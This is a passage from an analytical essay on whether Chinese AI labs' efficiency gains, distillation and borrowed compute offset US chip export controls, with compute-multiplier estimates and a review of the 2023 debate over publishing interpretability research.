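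| Sink logits | No figure | Let a head do nothing | Derived |

The sink logit owes the most to interpretability but has no measured saving. Engram is the only component that both owes something to interpretability in the narrow sense and has a measured saving, which is small. Research on internals may still have helped with the other rows. Engineers who design sparse attention know that heads concentrate on a few tokens, partly because researchers have been plotting attention for years. But the indexer learns what to select during training, so it would work the same way if its designers had never seen such a plot.

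### Better data

DeepSeek attributes much of its recent progress to data. For V4.1-Flash, it removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker AI models from the training data, reasoning that they mostly repeat what other texts already contain. It also added more recent code.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the combined effect of data and design. At six operations per active parameter and token, training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took

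6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 33 × 10¹² ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

and training V4.1-Flash, with 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, took about 4.3 × 10²⁴. Before any further training, the two models had similar scores in several areas. V4.1-Flash was ahead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 74.1 to 73.5, and on the programming test HumanEval by 79.4 to 76.8. If they were equally good, the compute multiplier would be about 2.2. But V4.1-Flash was well behind on a test of factual knowledge, at 42.3 against 55.2, and on one of long texts, at 45.2 against 51.5. The multiplier of 2.2 therefore applies to some skills and not to others, and the calculation ignores the cost of attention.

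The improvement from post-training was larger. On DeepSWE, a test in which AI agents carry out programming tasks, the finished V4.1-Flash scored 74.2 per cent, compared with 54.4 for V4-Flash and 62.7 for V4-Pro. DeepSeek used no new algorithms in post-training and credits essentially all of the gains from it to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks whose solutions software can check. Some of the 20-point gain over V4-Flash must also come from starting with a better model.

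The company uses AI agents to produce these tasks. One agent designs a task from an existing software project, another sets it up, several try to solve it, and another looks for mistakes and ways to cheat. All of this requires inference, so a laboratory's ability to improve its data depends partly on how much compute it has.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the output of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. It can learn more per token if it also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigned to alternative tokens.

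DeepSeek uses distillation to combine its own specialist models. For V4, it trained separate models for areas such as mathematics and programming, and then had a single student learn from more than ten of them. For V4.1-Flash, there were more than 40 teachers. The student writes an answer, a suitable teacher gives its own probabilities for every token, and training reduces the difference between the two:

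difference = sum over all tokens of *p*<sub>student</sub> × ln(*p*<sub>student</sub> / *p*<sub>teacher</sub>)

If the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 50 per cent each, and the teacher gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. The difference is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may learn only whether an attempt of several thousand tokens succeeded. Distillation gives it guidance on every token, so it can pick up a skill with much less trial and error. A laboratory that distils its own models has to pay to train the teacher, but one that distils a competitor's stronger model avoids much of that cost. The US government has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Commercial services don't normally reveal all of a model's probabilities,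 so an outsider has to rely mostly on the text it generates. Distillation doesn't require anyone to understand how the teacher works.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use fewer tokens. During the training of V4.1-Flash, each prompt stated an effort level from 1 to 100, and the model lost reward for every reasoning token, with a smaller penalty at higher levels. Users can choose how much the model reasons by setting the level. Raising it from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and took about 2.5 times as many tokens. Levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the accuracy of the highest level with less than half the tokens. For an operator short of chips, halving the tokens helps about as much as doubling decode speed.

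### Moonshot's figures

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and puts its overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that scaling efficiency here means how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute, so the figure is a compute multiplier. It is close to the 2.2 estimated for DeepSeek, although, like most of DeepSeek's comparisons, it compares a company's model with its own predecessor.

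Kimi attributes the gain to a combination of changes. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts per token, lets each layer select which earlier layers to draw on, and was trained with better data and methods. Most of its attention layers have a fixed-size memory, which codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes as a single 128-by-128 matrix per head. An ordinary head with keys and values of 128 numbers each would fill the same space after 64 tokens.

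None of these changes came from research into what trained models do. K3 does have a gate on its remaining attention layers, which may serve the same purpose as Alibaba's, but Moonshot doesn't say how much it contributes. Alibaba's gate had a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.15. Even if such gains multiplied perfectly, reaching 2.5 would take between six and seven of them at 1.15 each.

Moonshot has also adopted two of DeepSeek's methods. K2 used latent attention much like DeepSeek-V3's, and K3 kept it in 24 of its 93 layers. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that it replaces those 24 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each query in them now reads at most 2,048 earlier tokens instead of the whole text. Moonshot competes with DeepSeek and pays for its own chips, so it had little reason to make that change unless the savings were real.

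## Can efficiency make up for missing chips?

By the rough estimates above, DeepSeek and Moonshot each got 2 to 2.5 times as much out of their training compute within one generation of models, at least for some skills. Whether such gains can make up for missing chips depends on how many chips are missing and how much American labs improve in the meantime.

### How far behind is China?

No government or company publishes a full count of AI chips, so researchers estimate the US-China gap from shipments, spending or data-centre capacity. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, puts US compute at roughly 10 times China's. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic put the ratio at nearly 8 at the start of 2026, up from 3 in 2023, in an essay for the technology newsletter Exponential View, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本*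 (2026).

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions. It also cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. A quarter of the money at 1.6 times the price buys 1 / (4 × 1.6), or about 16 per cent, of the compute, so American companies would have bought about 6.4 times as much compute that year.

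The gap between individual companies can be larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This matters because a leading model needs many chips under one company's control. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors to train and that a leading model might take millions by 2030. Five laboratories hold most of America's training compute, while China's is split among many more, including the food-delivery company Meituan.

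The gap in model quality is much smaller. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index and compares when each country's best models reach a given score. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and the models that Alibaba and Moonshot released that autumn scored about 145. The scores have margins of error of about two points or more, so the lag is also approximate.

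Other estimates of the lag differ. Azhar and Petrovic cite one of eight months from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and one of three to six months from DeepSeek. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 2.7 per cent. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same measure rise. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models that a laboratory keeps for its own use.

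### Where the 4 to 7-fold figure comes from

An eightfold gap in chips seems too large for a lag of seven months. Azhar and Petrovic tried to explain the mismatch after a week of visits to 14 Chinese AI and robotics laboratories. They concluded that the laboratories get 4 to 7 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict. As Huxiu presents it, the argument runs like this:

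1. At the end of 2025, Chinese laboratories had access to about as much compute as American ones had two years earlier.
2. In 2023, American laboratories used most of their compute for training. Chinese companies now use perhaps half of theirs to serve users, so their training compute matches the American level of mid-2023.
3. If a model's ability depends only on compute, Chinese models should be at least two years behind.
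4. They are three to eight months behind, so greater efficiency must account for the difference.

Efficiency here means whatever the compute estimate doesn't explain, so the efficiency figure includes any error made in the other steps.

The growth rate of compute is one such weak point. The translation equates a factor of 4 to 7 with two to three years of compute, which implies that available compute roughly doubles each year (2² = 4 and 1.9³ ≈ 7). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used for notable individual models has grown faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, compute grows about 17-fold in two years.

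### Comparing single models

Comparisons between individual models avoid the guesswork about national totals. These are Epoch AI's figures, and it labels the compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative:

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
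| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | August 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Much of the three Chinese models' apparent efficiency advantage over GPT-4, released in 2023, is progress that both the US and China made. The Chinese models scored 13 to 20 points higher than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute, but OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120b made similar gains on both measures. It scored about a point more than DeepSeek's model and 5 to 6 points less than Alibaba's and Moonshot's.

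Chinese laboratories can appear anywhere from slightly to vastly more efficient than American ones, depending on which American model is used for comparison. Alibaba's and Moonshot's models used about a fifteenth as much compute as GPT-5 and scored 5 points lower. Grok 4 used more than 100 times as much compute as either Chinese model and scored only 2 points higher, though Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

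### Borrowed compute

Azhar and Petrovic took into account that Chinese companies use data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but outsiders can't easily count rented chips, and smuggled ones are even harder to count. If Chinese laboratories trained with twice as much compute as the estimate assumes, the factor falls by half, to between 2 and 3.5. Even Huawei's AI chips use high-bandwidth memory that, according to AI Frontiers, mostly comes from abroad, either bought or smuggled. The estimate could also be too low, because China's compute is spread over so many companies that each laboratory may have less than its American counterpart had in 2023.

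Distillation could explain more of the apparent efficiency than miscounted chips could, since the student model benefits from compute that a rival paid for. Epoch AI studied Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without a teacher, they would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to reach the same scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and over a hundred times as much on MATH, a mathematics test. Because the gain varies so much between the two tests, it is a poor guide to general ability. The best evidence from a wider range of tests is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a factor of 6.

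A student model doesn't need much text from its teacher. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. The student's size matters more. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, while students with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent. Students may also do better on popular tests than on other tasks, and they still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

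Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably can't close it. A several-fold gain would account for most of the 4 to 7-fold figure. It would also mean that part of what looks like efficiency is indirect dependence on American chips.

The efficiency factor depends much less on the choice of benchmark than on the estimates of compute. Azhar and Petrovic warn that developers can tune models to tests. But if compute doubles each year, a lag of eight months instead of three lowers the factor by only about a quarter.

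### How fast do training methods improve?

For a while, the standard answer came from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. They compared hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the compute needed for a given result halving every eight months. If everyone benefited equally, a laboratory with an eighth of its rival's chips could match the rival's current model in two years, after three halvings.

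Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before it. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model combining them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

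Most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. When the researchers compared LSTMs and transformers at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations by their estimate, where moving from LSTMs to early transformers gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, the change from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's, gave another factor of 3.7, and everything else gave 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold per year.

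The mathematics is simple. Suppose that the part of the error that training can still remove falls with compute *C* in this way:

old method: *a* / *C*^α

new method: *b* / *C*^β

To match what the new method achieves with compute *C*, the old one needs more compute by a factor of

constant × *C*^(β/α − 1).

If the two exponents are equal, the factor is the same for everyone. If the new method has the larger exponent, laboratories with more compute gain more. For example, when β/α = 1.2, a laboratory with eight times as much compute gets a factor that is 8^0.2, or about 1.5, times larger. If an American laboratory had that advantage over a Chinese one, an invention that gave it a factor of 3 would give the Chinese laboratory a factor of about 2.

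A laboratory short of chips would also be less likely to notice the value of such inventions, because they look unimpressive in small experiments and may even make a small model worse. It could still copy them once someone else had shown that they work.

A shortage of chips would deprive Chinese developers of part of the gain from a new invention only if it were as fundamental a change as the transformer, which helps more at larger scales. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, improvements to the transformer since 2017 were worth about as much at every scale tested. The Chinese models in the table also used hundreds of times as much compute as the 2023 reference point, so their developers already have the full benefit of the transformer itself.

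The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also leave out anything invented after 2023 and gains from data, which Patel and Han argued in September 2026 account for most recent progress in pretraining. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as 10 times more pretraining compute, although such models cost more to run. None of these estimates include savings in inference, such as DeepSeek's smaller cache.

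The 4 to 7-fold figure can be read as comparing a Chinese model with an equally good American one from six to eight months earlier. American methods also improved during those months, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 at the rate of 2.1-fold per year. That leaves Chinese laboratories with an efficiency lead of about 2.5 to 5-fold, before any allowance for distillation or uncounted chips. With those included, the lead could be small, and these data don't rule out that there is none.

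### Who benefits from a better method?

In a 2023 paper, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* lets more developers train a model of a given quality. The *performance effect* lets every developer train a better model with the compute it already has. Developers with the most compute can therefore still reach new capabilities first, even as others catch up with the old ones.

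Suppose an American laboratory has 800 units of compute and a Chinese one has 100. The Chinese laboratory discovers a method with a compute multiplier of 1.2, the top of the range estimated for Engram. The table shows how much compute each would need to do as well with the old method:

| | Chinese laboratory | American laboratory | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the discovery | 100 | 800 | 8.0 |
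| Chinese laboratory keeps it private | 120 | 800 | 6.7 |
| Both use it | 120 | 960 | 8.0 |

A private 1.2-fold efficiency gain narrows the gap a little. To close it, the Chinese laboratory would need twelve such gains, since 1.2¹² ≈ 8.9. The gains would have to work together and stay secret for a long time, and the rival would have to discover nothing meanwhile. At Epoch AI's 2024 rate, a 1.2-fold gain equals about two months of progress.

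If both laboratories use the method, the ratio returns to 8, but the Chinese laboratory can now train a model that was out of reach, because a model that used to need 110 units now needs 92. This access effect doesn't depend on what the American laboratory does. The performance effect is that the American laboratory can now build a model that used to take 960 units, which neither laboratory could build before.

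So whether efficiency gains defeat the controls depends on the controls' purpose. If the United States wants to prevent China from ever having models of a certain ability, the gains undermine that goal, whether or not they are shared. If it wants to keep a lead, gains that everyone shares don't help China catch up. A method whose value grows with compute would widen the gap. If it multiplied the smaller laboratory's effective compute by 1.2 and the larger one's by 1.3, the ratio between them would rise from 8 to 8.7.

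Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that observers call "fast follow". Under this strategy, China accepts that it may trail in compute and models for about ten years while it builds up its own chip production. In the meantime, it tries to stay no more than a year or two behind and relies on its strength in applying AI. A country with this plan needs the access effect far more than the lead.

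### Do the controls backfire?

Some analysts argue that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories better. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, from the American think tank Brookings, attributes China's focus on efficiency partly to limited access to large-scale compute and partly to scarce capital and government priorities. Azhar and Petrovic go further and compare the laboratories to Toyota, which learned to build good cars cheaply when steel and capital were scarce. They report that latent attention, DeepSeek's method for shrinking the cache, spread to models from Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories about a year after its release, and that some laboratories adopt only changes that improve efficiency by at least 20 per cent. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that controls on chips and hardware alone won't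 stop China from developing advanced AI.

The main objection is that discovering a better method also takes compute. DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for costing $5.576 million to train. Gregory Allen pointed out in testimony to a US House committee that this figure covers only the final, successful run (2,788,000 chip-hours at $2 each) and leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came first. Epoch AI finds that laboratories, including MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend most of their compute on experiments. They would need far fewer experiments if they could copy what others had discovered.

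Epoch AI also doubts that scarcity produces more inventions. A laboratory short of compute may take risks that a richer one would avoid, since a failed training run costs the richer one more. But scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer all came from OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute. American laboratories also pay better, and they can read what Chinese laboratories publish, so each side can learn from the other.

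At every meeting, Chinese researchers told Azhar and Petrovic that the laboratory had too little compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. American companies complain of shortages too, so they also have reason to use compute efficiently. This makes it hard to know which Chinese inventions would have appeared without the controls. DeepSeek would have wanted a smaller cache in any case, because that lowers the cost of every answer.

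The controls backfire only if the efficiency gains they cause outweigh the chips they take away. AI Futures Project estimates that sanctions raise the price of compute for Chinese companies by 60 per cent, so lifting them would let the companies buy 1.6 times as much for the same money. Three extra efficiency gains of 1.2 times each would make up for that, since 1.2³ ≈ 1.7. Closing the whole compute gap would take much larger gains, because most of it comes from Chinese companies spending less.

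Efficiency gains count towards offsetting the controls only if Chinese laboratories would have missed them without the controls and American laboratories can't copy them. Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods, which makes copying easier. They would probably also spend more if they could buy the best chips, which would make their true loss from the controls larger than 1.6. The claim that controls backfire could be right, but the evidence for it is mostly that Chinese laboratories are efficient. That doesn't show that the controls made them efficient, or that the gains exceed the losses.

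The argument that efficiency can make up for missing chips is stronger for running models than for training them. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country with 10 times the compute can run 10 times as many. This holds only if both countries use the same amount of compute for the same work, and they apparently don't. Azhar and Petrovic estimate that China processed about 9,000 trillion tokens in February 2026, compared with 4,000 trillion for the main Western providers. An editor's note in the Chinese translation gives a lower official figure of 140 trillion a day in March, or about 4,300 trillion for the month. Even by that figure, China processed about as many tokens as the Western providers with a fraction of the chips.

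A token from a small model takes less compute but may also accomplish less. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. American models still do better on the most complex tasks. Price reflects a developer's profit margin as well as its model's efficiency, but an advantage this large on routine work could replace many chips.

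### The November rule

Tencent held its quarterly results call on 18 November 2026, the day before the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that training would inevitably suffer because renting and building computing capacity both face constraints, and that the next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer. He gave this warning even though, by his account, the company's efficiency in training and inference is rising quickly every year and its Hy4 model had already been very efficient to train.

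These two statements fit together. The useful work a laboratory gets from its chips is roughly

number of chips × work per chip.

A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can lose half its chips once and still do as much work as before. But however efficient it becomes, it can do only half the work it could have done with all its chips. Tencent presumably counted on its yearly efficiency gains when it planned its next model, so those gains can't make up for an unexpected loss of chips. Greater efficiency also increases the amount of work lost with each missing chip.

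The rule affects training and inference differently. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the same call, reports that Tencent expects no effect on inference or cloud revenue for now, although it has withdrawn from some computing contracts it had paid for in advance. Lau expects Chinese chips to handle more of the company's inference over time. The largest savings described earlier apply to inference.

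Moonshot expects a more drastic effect, despite its efficiency gains. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If development time were inversely proportional to compute, that would mean Moonshot gets about half of its compute, or more, from abroad.

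The chip shortage affects cloud business as well as laboratories' training plans. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its previous pace in 2028.

### The crackdown on distillation

In September 2026, the FBI and two other US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and four other Chinese companies of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and training on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to Osmonbekov, the agencies claim the companies have extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024, and that this allowed DeepSeek to understate what its training cost. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to self-reliance in science and technology. Reuters' *China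 Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) warns that distillation could make the chip controls less effective.

The effects of the American companies' countermeasures are better evidence than the accusation. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One of The Business Times' unnamed sources attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. If so, at least one leading Chinese laboratory was relying on its rivals' models to stay on schedule. That would support the view that distillation accounts for some of the 4- to 7-fold figure, though a single delay isn't enough to estimate how much.

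Z.AI may also show that efficiency can partly make up for missing chips. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm this, the company will have partly replaced a larger model it couldn't finish in time with a more efficient one. It still hopes to release the larger model, but the November rule could delay that until early 2027 or later.

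Most of this evidence consists of forecasts. The rule took effect only on 19 November, and Chinese laboratories trained their current models before then. Moonshot's estimate comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, which hasn't happened. Companies may also blame the American rule for delays that have other causes.

Over time, the rule may affect the number of chips as well as their use. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect it to restrict access in the short term while giving Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip production. Even before the November rule, Epoch AI thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It also points out that laboratories with more compute can use more AI systems in their own research, which could widen the gap in models even if the gap in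 chips stays the same.

Models that Chinese laboratories train in 2027 will be better evidence of whether efficiency can make up for missing chips. If they stay about seven months behind while the gap in compute grows and American companies block most distillation, greater efficiency will be the most likely explanation. If the lag approaches or exceeds a year, the laboratories' earlier results probably depended more on foreign chips and foreign models than the 4 to 7-fold figure suggests.

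## Would keeping interpretability findings secret deny a rival these gains?

A laboratory that keeps an efficiency gain to itself can catch up a little or extend its lead, but a gain that everyone uses leaves the gap roughly unchanged. Chinese laboratories built some of their methods on findings that US researchers had published openly, so the US government might want to keep such findings secret.

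Interpretability researchers argued about secrecy in 2023 because of safety concerns rather than China. Many of them study models to make AI safer, and they worried that their findings would help laboratories everywhere, including American ones, build dangerous systems sooner.

### The 2023 dispute

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), the safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings about models' internals could raise capabilities faster than they improve safety. A finding might improve models directly, though they knew of no case where one had. It might also motivate someone else's design. The researchers behind two papers had confirmed that Anthropic's work on induction heads was a core motivation. Or an interpretability tool might speed up developers' experiments by showing whether a model had learned a certain concept.

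Hobbhahn and Chan weren't reassured that there were only two cases. They expected interpretability to become useful for safety and for capabilities at about the same pace, so the small number might only mean that the field was still too weak to help with either. They also expected a few findings to have most of the effect, so publishing five harmless papers wouldn't show that the sixth was harmless. Their example was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts in a vector than the vector has numbers. They thought that understanding it could conceivably cut the compute a transformer needs by a factor of ten. At Epoch AI's 2024 rate, ordinary progress would take more than two years to achieve the same reduction.

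They recommended that researchers decide case by case, showing risky findings only to a few trusted people and publishing harmless ones as widely as they like. They also recommended waiting when in doubt, because nobody can take back a finding once it is online.

Other researchers who gave their views in the same post disagreed. Neel Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought that worrying about indirect effects on capabilities would paralyse it. Nanda also thought that most research that would be harmful to publish isn't worth doing. Stephen Casper doubted that interpretability was the right category to worry about, since any basic machine learning research carries the same risk, and most techniques for making models more interpretable also make them perform worse.

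Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more worried. Soares guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to findings that would significantly improve models, and accepted that ending open publication would slow the field's growth. But Soares expected interpretability, if it succeeded, to produce serious capability gains before it made AI safe, and wanted researchers to stop publishing before those gains arrived. They would still share findings freely within a network of people who had promised not to use them to build stronger models. Soares also thought it much more important to keep direct work on capabilities private.

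*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (Wache, 2023) presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Wache didn't expect H3 or its successor Hyena to end up in the best models, but took them as evidence that understanding models leads to better ones. Chan replied in the comments that several papers had credited interpretability for an advance, but that to Chan's knowledge none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, and Chan saw no reason to expect H3 to be different. But Chan added that a single exception could matter a great deal.

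### Has any of it reached a leading model?

Chan's claim was reasonable in 2023 but is now out of date. DeepSeek's V4 models use sink logits and V4.1-Flash uses Engram, and both techniques owe something to interpretability. V4.1-Flash is close enough to the frontier to count as evidence against the claim. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model performs about as well as the best closed models on standard tests of AI agents, though not on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

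Chan was closer to the truth about the size of the gains. DeepSeek has not published any measurement of how much either technique contributes to these models. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) mentions reports that the sink term made the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss models more stable, but gives no figure. Engram's multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2 equals one or two months of progress at Epoch AI's rate, so DeepSeek would have lost little even if secrecy had kept it from ever thinking of Engram.

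Others see a larger contribution. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits the study of outlier values and attention sinks with "numerous fundamental improvements". It concedes that much of this study was ad hoc, a mixture of intuition and trial and error, but still counts it as interpretability. The claim is fair if interpretability is defined that broadly. But a secrecy rule based on the same definition would be hard to write, because it would have to cover engineers who are trying to work out why their own software fails.

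The public record is also incomplete, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the full designs of their best models. They may already be using findings that nobody outside has heard of, in which case secrecy has worked.

### How the findings travelled

The time between a finding's publication and the first method that openly used it ranged from nothing, when both appeared in the same paper, to two years:

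| Finding | Published | Used in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | 2022, by Anthropic | H3 (Stanford, December 2022); RazorAttention (Huawei, July 2024) |
| Attention sinks in language models | September 2023, by MIT, Meta and others | StreamingLLM (same paper); gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025); V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) |
| How early layers assemble names | January 2024, by Google | Engram (DeepSeek and Peking University, January 2026); V4.1-Flash (September 2026) |
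| Retrieval heads | April 2024, by Peking University, MIT and others | RazorAttention (July 2024); DuoAttention (MIT and others, October 2024) |

Lack of access can't explain the longer delays. Ghandeharioun and colleagues published the experiment with "Diana, Princess of Wales" in *Patchscopes* (2024), and anyone in China could read it that day. Cheng and colleagues gave it as a reason for Engram two years later, so a six-month delay in publication would probably have changed nothing. Huawei used the work on retrieval heads within three months, so a delay might have mattered there. But the lead researcher on that work was at Peking University, and an American secrecy rule wouldn't have applied to a discovery made partly in Beijing.

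The sink logit reached DeepSeek through an American competitor, OpenAI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites both Evan Miller's essay and the StreamingLLM paper, and *DeepSeek-V4* credits both OpenAI and the StreamingLLM paper. The idea had been public for two years in a personal blog post and a university paper, and it appeared in a Chinese model within a year of OpenAI's using it. OpenAI may have helped simply by showing that the idea was worth using in a serious model.

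Ideas have also gone from China to the United States, some of them far more important than any in the table. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of residual networks, which a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced in 2015. In these networks, each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Google's researchers used this design in the transformer two years later, and nearly every language model still uses it. Residual networks didn't come from interpretability, but they show what a country can gain from a rival's open research.

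American researchers also use Chinese work closer to this subject, though the examples are smaller. Three months after Huawei published RazorAttention, the DuoAttention team at MIT compared its own method with it. NVIDIA tested KVzap, its method for shrinking the cache, partly on Alibaba's open models. Alibaba's gate and Engram are the two training gains with some connection to interpretability that leading models now use. Both come from Chinese laboratories that described them in detail, and Cheng and colleagues put Engram's code online. If American researchers stopped publishing and Chinese researchers did the same in return, the United States could lose about as much as it withheld.

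### Could anyone have kept them secret?

Keeping attention sinks secret would have required silencing many people. Clark and colleagues described the behaviour in BERT in 2019. The explanation that attention heads need a way to do nothing came from three separate sources within a few months in 2023: Bondarenko and colleagues' work on low-precision numbers, Miller's essay, and work by Xiao and colleagues at MIT, Meta, Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA. Gu, who led the later experiments on when sinks emerge, was at the National University of Singapore. Anyone can also see the sink in an afternoon by plotting an open model's attention.

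The same is true of redundant layers, which Baichuan's researchers in China and Gromov and colleagues in the United States both wrote about in March 2024, using nearly the same measurement. Meituan built its n-gram tables without relying on the research that Engram's designers, Cheng and colleagues, cite. That research includes several studies of how models build up meaning layer by layer, the oldest from 2019, so without *Patchscopes* the designers would have lost little more than a vivid example.

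Releasing a model also reveals its design. OpenAI released gpt-oss so that other people could run it, and running it correctly requires the formula for its attention, including the sink term. OpenAI could have kept that term secret only by withholding the model.

Wache suggested learning from military research, which reaches the researchers who need it without becoming public. Wache thought this would be easier for interpretability because no adversary was trying very hard to obtain it. That may have been true of the problem Wache had in mind, but it isn't true of a contest with another state over AI. Soares's proposed network doesn't fit such a contest either. Its members would promise not to use their findings to improve models, whereas a government trying to stay ahead of China would want American companies to use them. Every company that used the findings would have to share them with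 its engineers, some of whom would later change jobs.

Secrecy would also require ending a lot of existing collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. US export controls generally don't cover openly published research, so the US government would need new rules or voluntary agreements to keep findings secret.

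A finding is easier to keep secret if making it requires a very large model. Outsiders can't inspect the insides of a closed model, and a laboratory short of chips can't train its own very large model and look for the same thing there. Such a laboratory might also overlook inventions that help only at a large scale. But researchers made all the findings in the table on models that were small or open to anyone.

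### What cooperation on safety would give away

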